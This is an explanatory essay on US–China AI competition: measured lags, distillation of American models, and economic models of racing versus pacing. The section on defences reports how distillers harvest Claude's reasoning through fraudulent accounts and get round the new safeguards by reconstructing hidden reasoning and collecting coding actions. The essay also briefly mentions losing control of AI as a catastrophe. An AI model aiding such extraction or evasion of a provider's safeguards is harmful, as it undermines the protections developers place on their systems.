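# Does the Fast Spread of AI Capabilities Favour Cooperation and Defence over Racing for a Lead?

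## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies in the United States and China compete to advance the frontier of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the capabilities of the best models at any given time. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have usually reached new capabilities first. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have lately matched many of them within months. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how governments should respond. Some want their country to stay as far ahead as it can. Others conclude that governments should instead work on keeping a few dangerous capabilities out of most hands, reaching agreements with rivals, and preparing society for the capabilities that will spread regardless.

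### What a lead is

A lead is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. The follower's lag is the same length of time. Researchers estimate it by giving both sides' models the same tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in December 2026, China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, so the American lead by this measure is six and a half months.

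That number is backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 contrasts it with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. This gap is a forecast that depends on guesses about the follower's chips, its staff and how much AI itself helps with research. Catch-up time simplifies the forecast by assuming that the leader stops, and measures how long the follower would then need to reach the leader's current level.

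Lag and catch-up time can differ a lot. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan works through a case where a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that halts. The follower slows as the gap closes because much of its speed comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the paper's model to them, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not measurements.

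A single count of months also leaves out a lot. A follower can draw level in coding and still trail elsewhere, as scaling01 points out. The count also depends on which dates are used. Epoch AI, a research group whose estimates many people use, goes by public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Rankings also change with every release. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it ranked ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

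### How capabilities spread

Diffusion is the spread of a capability, by any route, from those who first had it to others. Economists often use the word for the slower process of firms and offices adopting a technology. Four routes come up most often.

- Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another; in the campaigns that Chris McGuire describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a company puts hundreds of thousands or millions of queries to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers.
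- Open-weight release hands over a finished model, because the developer publishes its trained parameters, the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download, modify and run it.
- Published research lets competitors adopt a technique from a paper or a blog post without first having to discover it.
- Theft covers the spies, hackers and insiders who carry off trade secrets or the weights themselves.

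Capabilities also spread when researchers change jobs and through gossip. A company that waits a few months can buy the datasets and practice environments on which the leaders trained, often for far less. ChinaTalk uses the term "drafting" for everything a follower gains from staying close behind a leader, including through distillation. The term comes from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. ChinaTalk estimates that China trails by six or seven months with drafting and would trail by thirteen or fourteen without it.

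How much of this is due to distillation is politically disputed. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that distillation is far from the only thing that lets them follow so fast. Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai, by contrast, read an April 2026 American government memorandum on distillation as an effort to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.

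Drafting also helps a follower keep up, but not overtake. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a company with little computing power to keep up with richer rivals. It can invent better algorithms faster than they do, replicate their innovations, or train on their models' output, which is called distillation. Only invention gives it a chance of overtaking them. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, seems to have reached a similar view as a follower. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he forbade his AI division to distil other companies' models, and Chinese media reported that one reason was his belief that copying can narrow the gap but can hardly let a company catch up and move ahead.

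### What governments and companies can aim for

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to be ahead of a rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) measures this with an economic model that compares how fast competing companies develop with how fast they would develop under a common rule. Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up, though it need not mean a halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in September 2026. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he wants model training to continue while companies improve their safeguards and independent evaluators check them.

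Racing and pacing both concern the frontier as a whole, while nonproliferation tries to keep one dangerous ability at a time out of the hands of most actors. Toner drew this distinction in 2025. She calls whatever system is most capable today a frontier target, and a particular ability in any system, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, a fixed-capability target. Training the world's best model costs more every year, but reproducing last year's best gets cheaper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner therefore expects any fixed ability to reach almost everyone eventually. She proposes using the time before then, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, withstand and repair harm from a capability that has spread.

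### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for moving policy away from racing runs as follows.

1. Leads in AI last only months, and nobody can lengthen them at an acceptable cost.
2. A lead that its holder cannot keep is worth little.
3. Racing raises the risk for everyone, the winner included.
4. Withholding specific dangerous capabilities, reaching agreements and building resilience keep their value when leads are short.

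The conclusion is that governments should shift their effort from staying ahead to the three aims in the fourth premise.

The argument starts from the premise that frontier AI capabilities spread quickly and that slowing their spread would take heavy restrictions. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, make both claims in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that rivals, and states above all, can match frontier capabilities within months, because the core techniques are common knowledge and AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. Holding capabilities back for longer would, they argue, take licences for new models and limits on open-weight releases and even on paid access to closed models. This second claim is about criminals and other misusers. Kapoor and Narayanan call American controls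 on chip exports, which are meant to keep a lead over China, a modest measure on which reasonable people can differ. Extending their point from misusers to rival states needs a further argument.

The claim that a brief lead is worth little depends on what kind of race AI is. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* separates definite races from indefinite ones. A marathon is definite because the first runner across the line has won and nobody can reverse the result. If the competition in AI has no finish line, a lead is useful only while it lasts, and only to someone who can use it in that time. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that armed forces need years to absorb a new technology, so a lead of three to seven months over rival models gives them almost no advantage on the battlefield. Sam Roggeveen, of the Lowy Institute in Australia, compares AI to nuclear weapons. He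 doubts that coming second, third or fourth to the bomb mattered as much during the Cold War as it would have in the Second World War. If he is right, how much it matters who is first in AI depends on which of those two situations the United States and China are in.

The argument that racing is dangerous comes from economics. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies whose research all adds to one shared chance of disaster. A company that speeds up hopes to win the prize, but its competitors and everyone else share the added danger, so each company has reason to go faster than the companies would choose together. Gan applies the idea to two countries. In his scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both race at full speed and 27 percent if they pause together for twelve months while safety research continues. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including a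 75 percent chance of catastrophe from unpaced development by the leader alone, and Gan offers them as an illustration, not an estimate.

The last premise combines three policies that rest on different reasons. Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability by even a few months gives defenders time to prepare. Resilience helps no matter who has the ability or when they got it. An agreement can benefit both sides when neither expects to get out of the other's reach, because it spares them the risk and cost of racing. But it needs a response window, which is the time a country has to act after its rival secretly breaks the agreement and before the rival gains from the breach.

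Few people argue for all four premises. Kapoor and Narayanan want resilience and regard nonproliferation as brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Toner accepts limited delays but rejects trying to deny a capability to everyone permanently. She also says that her argument does not cover the lead over other great powers or the danger of people losing control of AI systems. The premises come from people with different concerns, and someone can accept one and reject another without contradiction.

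### The reply

Defenders of racing answer that even a partial lead can matter at a critical moment. A lead of a few months may be enough if the leader gains a decisive advantage in that time, meaning a lasting position that rivals cannot reverse by catching up later.

Anthropic published the fullest version of the argument in May 2026. The company has an interest in the question, since it is American and competes with the Chinese developers it writes about, and it says openly that it wants democracies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. In *2028* (2026), which contrasts two scenarios for that year, Anthropic argues that a government can put a new military or hacking capability into use within weeks. Its example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and combines software vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic writes that if a Chinese company had built such a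 model first, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. The company rejects the idea of a finish line and expects the contest for advantage to continue without end, but it still thinks the timing of each advance is important.

Anthropic disputes more than the second premise. It holds that leads can grow, and that tighter controls on chips and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects talks with Beijing to go best when the United States is far ahead. But it accepts much of the third premise, warning that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models too soon and make governments reluctant to regulate. It sees this danger as a reason to seek a longer lead, which is the opposite of the argument's conclusion.

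Amodei has since argued, in remarks quoted in Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because beyond that point Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. On this view, the lead provides time for safety work. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

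### How the debate developed

Talk of an AI race predates today's models. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to a Chinese government plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and to American companies that soon cited Chinese competition when they faced regulation, as Mark Zuckerberg did before the US Senate in 2018. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts put the American lead at three years or more. In December 2024, Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* warned against relying on that lead, because migrating talent, espionage and open-source work would narrow the gap in algorithms. A month later, DeepSeek released its R1 model, which rivalled the best American ones at a lower cost.

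The two positions took their present form in 2025. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strict nonproliferation regime against terrorists and other malicious users, and Toner responded with her essay on adaptation buffers. Kapoor and Narayanan argued for resilience the same year in *AI as Normal Technology*. Racing remained the stronger theme in Congress. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who in May 2025 wanted to beat China by outracing it in innovation rather than burdening developers with European-style rules.

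Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards, and Alibaba previewed a strong model of its own. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Vincent Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. A joint assessment by American and British government institutes put Kimi K3 closer to six months behind in hacking ability. Some analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* thought the model showed the limits of American chip controls. McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought China needed American technology more than before, since the White House had accused Moonshot of training on banned American chips and on data taken from American models.

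Both governments drew on the episode. Xi Jinping opened the Shanghai conference where Moonshot showed the model. He promised open-source AI as an international public good, according to The Business Times' *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*. In September, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" as he rejected calls to slow down.

### Three questions that people run together

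Much of the quarrel comes from treating three questions as one: whether leads are short, whether racing is wise, and whether the alternatives work.

People who agree on the length of the American lead can still disagree about whether to race. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The presenter of the 80,000 Hours episode starts from nearly the same figure but wants AI made safe before anyone builds stronger systems, even if that means slowing down. Others think the number of months is the wrong measure. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage lies in having about nine times as much computing power, and that pacing is therefore feasible. On the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question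 for pacing*, ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, which depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown.

A case against racing does not show that the alternatives would succeed. Toner concedes that if AI advances very fast, the buffers may be too short for society to adapt, and an agreement between rivals can fail even if neither gains much from racing. Each alternative therefore needs its own evidence. The argument's starting claim, that leads last only months, also needs evidence, which has to come from measurement.

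## How long a lead in AI lasts

### Lags on general tests

Epoch AI keeps the most widely used record of the gap between American and Chinese models. It combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that score, Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate uses data on models up to December 2025.

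The lead has varied widely around its average. SCSP, an American think tank, tracks it in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), using approximate scores from Epoch's chart. The best American model led by about 26 points in September 2023. The lead shrank to about 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew to about 9 by November 2025.

A gap in points converts only roughly into months. The best American score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December, a little under one point a month. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out the same month and scored about 145, which at that pace puts it some eight months behind. But Epoch's margin of error spans more than eight points for GPT-5.2 Pro and about six for DeepSeek-V3.2, and six points is about half a year of progress. An average over three years of releases is therefore more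 reliable than headlines about a single release.

This may be why informed people disagreed so widely in June 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cited both Stanford University's AI Index, which suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American lead, and Sacks's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead. The two conflict less than they seem to, since a few points on a test can equal several months of progress.

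The usual estimate for open-weight models is lower. In Fast Company Middle East, Shayne Longpre, a doctoral candidate at MIT who studies AI policy, puts them three to six months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, citing Epoch's research. Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag are largely measured on the same models. Much of the difference between the two figures probably comes from the methods used and the periods covered.

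### Lags in hacking ability

A dangerous skill can spread on a different schedule from general ability, so government institutes measure hacking separately. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same two sets of tests. One has 70 short tasks, ranging from what a data analyst with little security knowledge could manage to expert work, and each model got five attempts at each task. In the other, each model must attack simulated computer networks from beginning to end without help. Attacking one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. AISI then matched each open model with the closed model that did about as well and counted the months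 between their releases.

The strongest open model was GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released in June 2026. On the short tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On the networks it matched only Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

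AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. On one network, The Last Ones, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was itself below the frontier in hacking, so V4-Pro's lag there was longer than seven months. The narrowing of the gap may also be temporary. GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before the spring of 2026, and in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that AISI has observed. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. But AISI did not tune its tests to get the most out of the open models, so it may slightly underrate them.

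An early indication came from Kimi K3, which AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested within days of its release. One test asked models to turn each of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into a working attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven.

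McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, reads the assessment as showing a lag of about six months, though it gives no figure in months. He puts China six to eight months behind overall. The institutes warn that Kimi K3's overall hacking score rests on a single benchmark and has a wide margin of error. In their results, Kimi K3 beat the best open model of June but was still well short of the American leaders.

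Part of that gap soon closed. By October, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, CAISI had assessed a newer Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, as the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far and able to build attacks from end to end. The article also reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu extracted hacking skills from American models to build it.

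### What release dates leave out

Epoch and AISI both measure the lag between public releases. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January, uses it in-house and releases it in April, and a Chinese company releases an equally good model in October, as soon as it is ready. The release dates give a lag of six months, but the American company had the capability nine months before its rival. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven to correct for this, and presents the addition as a personal estimate.

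The date from which to measure a lead depends on what the lead is for. A government that hopes to use a new capability before its rivals will care about when its own companies first had it. A hospital defending its network usually gets the model only when it goes on sale, so its head start is shorter.

Release dates distort the lag in another way. scaling01 points out that companies launch models only every few weeks to several months, so outsiders see progress in steps. AISI measured each open model against its own release date, when a follower's lag is smallest. By definition, the lag then grows by a month every month until the follower releases something better. A company that goes four months between strong models can therefore be four months behind on launch day and nearly eight months behind just before its next launch. Both distortions make the American lead look shorter than it is.

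### How much of the pace is borrowed

A follower's lag depends partly on its own work and partly on what it takes from the leader. To separate the two, researchers have to estimate how far behind China would be if it could take nothing from the leader. The most often repeated estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. As ChinaTalk reports it, the calculation has three steps.

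1. The top American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months. IFP calibrated this figure against the little evidence there is, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1.

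If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, gives a lead of about 13 months, and each doubling adds the same amount, then each adds about three and a quarter months. 80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is two doublings and so would shorten the lead by about six and a half months. The remaining six and a half months match the lag that 80,000 Hours reports from tests.

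That match is weaker support than it looks, because anything that helps a follower do more with fewer chips could explain the same gap. Step two assumes that Chinese and American companies turn computing power into capability equally well. If Chinese engineers were more efficient, some of the 6.5 months would be their own achievement. ChinaTalk doubts this and cites Anson Ho of Epoch, who sees little reason why companies with few chips should find better algorithms faster than companies with many. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, and they also adopt the efficiency tricks that the others publish.

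Step three has less support. An article from The Economist, republished by the Hindustan Times in October 2026, describes a DeepSeek experiment in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 percent to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples written by the company's strongest model. This is a big gain, but the small model was weak and learned from a much stronger one. A model already close to the frontier would presumably gain less from each example.

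ChinaTalk's correction for unreleased models also casts doubt on the calculation. If the real American lead is nine months and distillation has shortened it by six and a half, the lead without distillation would exceed fifteen months, which is more than the gap in computing power explains. Either distillation shortens the lead by less than IFP thinks, or American companies have some advantage besides chips.

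Other estimates suggest that the lead could be about twice as long, or longer, without distillation. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, told The Economist that the gap, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts the present lead at six to nine months and thinks it could be closer to 18 without distillation. Anthropic has asked Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation, so it has a reason to rate the effect highly.

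### The case that China's progress is homegrown

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026) and found that distillation had spread from university experiments into industry. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

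The documents cannot settle that dispute, because they show that the practice is common but not how much it contributes. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. They cautioned that relying too heavily on the method could stifle original work.

China produces plenty of original AI work. AI Under Heaven counts DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, a technique that makes models more efficient, among its ground-breaking innovations. The Economist's article adds that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin, though this counts where people come from and not where they work. AI Under Heaven concludes, however, that Chinese innovation mostly goes into products that imitate American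 ones, and that Chinese equivalents of a new American model tend to arrive four to six months after it.

Beren (2026), an engineer at the AI company Zyphra, argues for the homegrown view in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren writes that distilled data mostly gets a model started, and that the big leaps come later, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Beren also sees no fundamental obstacle to Chinese experts writing the starting data themselves, and says companies distil because it is far cheaper than managing people.

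If this is right, cutting off distillation would force Chinese companies to use more of their scarce computing power, but it would not stop their progress. Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of computing power, and American companies now use more than half of theirs for such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to The Economist's article. A Chinese company that could no longer copy the results would have to do more of that training itself, with far fewer chips. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation helps most with skills for which a company has no full training process of its own, and calls most distillation rather benign.

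The closest thing to an experiment is ByteDance's ban on distillation, which Zhang announced in July 2026. He acknowledged that it was causing the company to fall behind. ByteDance is one of China's richest technology companies, so poorer ones would probably fall further behind without distillation. This is a single case, and the evidence is a paraphrase of what one executive told his staff.

A laboratory can borrow from a leader without access to its model. Epoch AI describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information to go on. Several companies followed soon after OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. Once one laboratory has shown that something can be done, others know that the effort is worth making.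 They do the work themselves, but they would have started later without the leader's example, and security measures cannot stop them from following it.

### The scale of distillation

Most of the numbers on distillation come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which shows that rivals can start learning from a new release within a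 day.

By September, Anthropic's count of these exchanges was almost twelve times the February total. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the counts. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in fourteen days of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu in June and July. Alibaba's operators added to every request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba then trained its Qwen models on the results. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some of its own customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi.

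SCSP notes that the earlier counts are lower bounds, cover different periods, and come from a company's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. China's commerce ministry says that American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

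Two days before Anthropic's September report, the FBI and other American agencies also accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models, including those of OpenAI, Google and xAI, since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). McGuire points out that Kimi K3 has also often introduced itself to users as Claude. Even so, a count of exchanges does not measure how much a model learned from them.

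### How well the defences work

In October Anthropic reported early evidence, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), that new methods have cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. This reasoning is the text the model writes while it works through a problem, and distillers value it more than the final answer. Anthropic now keeps reasoning from moving between accounts, filters suspicious requests automatically and charges for some of the requests it blocks. It also bans accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign begins. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds the company's claim that the filter blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. OpenAI reports a similar gain. According to ChinaTalk, testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning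 has fallen from 54 percent to less than 1 percent.

Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the results come from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company admits it does not know how long they will hold. ChinaTalk quotes Anthropic's expectation that "attackers will find ways around these safeguards" and describes some of those ways. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically after training on the reconstructions. In coding, a customer has to see which files Claude edits and which tests it runs, because much of that happens on the customer's own machine. A rival can collect those actions, check the code by running it, and train on whatever works. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have drafted most in coding.

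Defences are also limited by how many exchanges would still get through. If Alibaba's exchanges fell by 90 percent, 15 million would be left, nearly as many as Anthropic counted for three companies together in February. Defences that cannot stop a follower may still slow it by forcing it to learn from an older model. According to Infobae, Zhipu first went after the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found it too well protected and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

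### Whether the lead can grow

By late November 2026 there were signs that the gap was widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that it could grow from between three and six months to as many as nine. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Part of that difference comes from a recent change in the testing firm's method, which lowered some Chinese models' standing. No one can yet attribute the rest to the new defences, because the American government was closing off access to rented chips in Asia in the same months, and Zhipu had reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. Models trained on data from the summer would also still have been coming out.

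The argument's first premise is that leads in AI last only months and that nobody can lengthen them. Leads do last only months. The longest lag Epoch has measured since 2023 is fourteen months, and even Chhabra's estimate for a world without distillation goes no higher than about eighteen. The claim that nobody can lengthen them is much weaker. If IFP is roughly right, the present lead is about half of what the difference in computing power would produce, and the other half is lost through channels that companies have only recently begun to close.

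A lead gets harder to lengthen as it grows, however. By the rule implied in IFP's figures, doubling the American advantage in chips would add only about three months, and a lead of 26 months would take 256 times as much computing power as China has. Stopping all distillation would add as much time as quadrupling the present chip advantage, but followers would still learn from published ideas and from the leader's example. Anthropic's new defences may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to The Economist. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much the company or country in the lead would gain from a few more months.

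## Whether a lead that leaks is still worth racing for

The case against racing is that a few more months of lead are worth little if the holder cannot keep them, and that racing for them endangers everyone, including the winner. Economists have built models that bear on both claims, several of them in 2026. Nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI is or how much the winner stands to gain, so the figures in these models only describe scenarios. The models still help show what each claim depends on.

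### What a head start buys

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories competing during what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for research into stronger models. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. One laboratory will win a commercial prize worth three times what a laboratory is worth without it. A catastrophe at any laboratory, such as losing control of an AI, destroys the value of all three.

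A laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win the prize, but customers can still switch to a later model. In Gan's formula, each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) is the contest's sensitivity. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a one-month lead multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a twelve-month lead by about 2.5. Against two rivals that are level with each other, a laboratory has a 55 percent chance of the prize with a one-year lead, 44 percent with six months, 35 percent with one month, and 33 percent with no lead.

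So a one-month lead is worth very little here, and a six-month lead is worth something. If a laboratory is worth 1 without the prize and the prize is worth 3, a one-in-three chance of winning gives the laboratory an expected value of 2. A one-month lead raises that to 2.05, and a six-month lead raises it to 2.3. But the first month of lead adds 1.7 percentage points to the chance of winning and the thirteenth adds 1.8, so a laboratory that is barely ahead has about as much reason to want another month as one that is a year ahead.

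### Why each laboratory speeds up

Suppose three laboratories are level and one speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner. Collecting its money a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent at the model's discount rate. Its chance of the prize also rises by 1.7 percentage points, which raises its expected value of 2 by 0.05, or 2.5 percent. Its total gain is 2.75 percent.

Racing raises the chance of catastrophe. Gan measures this with the value of a month, which is how much the total danger over the takeoff period falls if development takes one month longer. If only one of the three laboratories slows down, the danger falls by a third as much. That laboratory will therefore accept a month's delay only if the value of a month is at least three times its own gain of 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Gan calls this the hurdle and writes it as Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

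- N is the number of laboratories, here 3, and r is the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. Nr is therefore 0.75 percent, and it would be the whole hurdle if speed did not help to win the prize.
- κ is the contest's sensitivity, 0.075 a month.
- N − 1 is the number of rivals from whom a faster laboratory can take a share of the odds, here 2.
- π is the prize's share of everything at stake in the industry, here 0.5. The term κ(N − 1)π therefore comes to 7.5 percent.

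Suppose a common rule sets one pace for all three laboratories. One of them will win the prize at any pace, so going faster no longer improves a laboratory's chances, and whoever sets the rule weighs the whole danger instead of a third of it. The hurdle then falls to r, or 0.25 percent a month, one thirty-third of the hurdle for a racing laboratory.

Racing laboratories devote 50 percent of their computing power to research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they would devote 0.06 percent, take 69 months and face a 6 percent chance. If the rule could delay them by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent. The race depends on both the contest and the laboratories' disregard for danger to others. Without the contest they would devote 0.33 percent to research, and if each counted all the danger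 it adds they would devote 3.1 percent.

In this scenario even a laboratory certain to win would be better off without the race, which supports the third premise in its strongest form. A guaranteed prize is worth 4, but a 25 percent chance of survival and an 18-month wait reduce its expected value to just under 1. Under the common rule, a one-in-three chance of the prize is worth 2, and a 94 percent chance of survival and a 69-month wait reduce that to about 1.6.

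One laboratory cannot fix this by holding back. If it cuts its research to the common-rule level while the others do as they like, they cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. More spending on safety does not stop the race either. On 29 September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of internal controls and outside audits that puts no limit on speed. Gan calculates that if every laboratory spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety, racing laboratories would put all the rest into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety spending under a common rule.

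### Where the figures come from

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend 50 percent on research and calculated the value of κ that would make them do so, without observing how much a head start matters to customers or investors. The calculation therefore cannot show that laboratories race, or that a year's lead is worth a 55 percent chance of the prize.

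The lower of Gan's two risk levels shows why this matters for the second premise. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the hurdle that explains the same speed is only 1.7 percent a month. That hurdle implies a κ of about 0.01, and a year's head start then raises the chance of winning the prize from 33 to just 36 percent. The same behaviour is therefore consistent with a year's lead being either valuable or nearly worthless, depending on how much danger the laboratories are willing to accept for it.

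The lower risk level also weakens the claim that racing harms the winner. By the payoff formula, a laboratory certain of the prize would now have an expected value of 2.9 from racing and only 1.7 under the common rule. A laboratory would prefer to race whenever its chance of winning was above about 46 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk even lower, at 5 to 10 percent. At that level, laboratories would race even if speed won them no prize, because they would value the month saved more than the danger they take into account.

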